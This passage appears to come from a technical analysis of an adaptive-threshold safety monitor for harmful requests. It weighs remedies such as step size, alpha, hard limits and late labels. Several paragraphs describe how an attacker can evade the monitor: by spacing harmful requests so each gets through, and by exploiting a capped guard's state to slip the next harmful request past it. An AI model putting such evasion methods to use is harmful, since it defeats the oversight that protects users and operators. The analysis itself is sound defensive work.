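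**A larger step** shortens bursts more than any other change to the adaptive update. It also speeds recovery after a long burst, but it makes the monitor react more strongly to isolated misses, which then cause about ten times as many false alarms. It doesn't help against spaced attacks, since nineteen harmless requests still offset each miss, and it worsens the overshoot from late labels.

**A smaller α**, by contrast, barely shortens the longest run, which falls only from 106 to 102 because almost all of it comes from the slack. It does more against an attacker who spaces harmful requests so that every one gets through, who can send only one in a hundred instead of one in twenty. It also helps when harm is fairly common. If 2% of requests are harmful, a 1% limit eventually forces the monitor to catch half of them. But the threshold takes five times as long to recover after each miss, and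 false alarms rise accordingly.

**A hard limit** on the running total of misses prevents an excess at any time but allows ever longer bursts of misses after quiet periods. Capping the unused allowance or counting misses over windows fixes this with almost no downside on ordinary days. During an attack, however, the guard that enforces the limit escalates requests without looking at their scores, and an attacker can exploit this. With a limit of 25 misses in 500 requests, an attacker who gets one harmful request through in every twenty soon keeps the guard at its limit. The guard then escalates the nineteen harmless requests in between and lets the next harmful one through. To do this, the attacker must know the monitor's state well and control the timing of requests. Running the adaptive update underneath the guard makes the attack harder if the update also counts the misses that the guard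 prevented, because the threshold then keeps falling while the guard is active.

All of these remedies treat every miss alike, so they cannot stop misses from concentrating on the same rare, high-stakes requests. Preventing that requires separate limits for each group of requests. The remedies also depend on labels, so operators still need audits to find misses that nobody reports.

Late labels are a particular problem for hard limits. A strict guard has to count every request the monitor lets through as a miss until the label arrives, because it may be one. If labels take an hour and 10,000 requests arrive each day, about 417 requests are waiting for a label at any time. Under a limit of 25 misses in 500 requests, the monitor can have let through at most 25 of these, so it must escalate about 94% of all traffic even if no request is harmful. To avoid this, the operator has to allow nearly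 400 misses above the limit, about as many as the label delay adds to the bound for the adaptive update.
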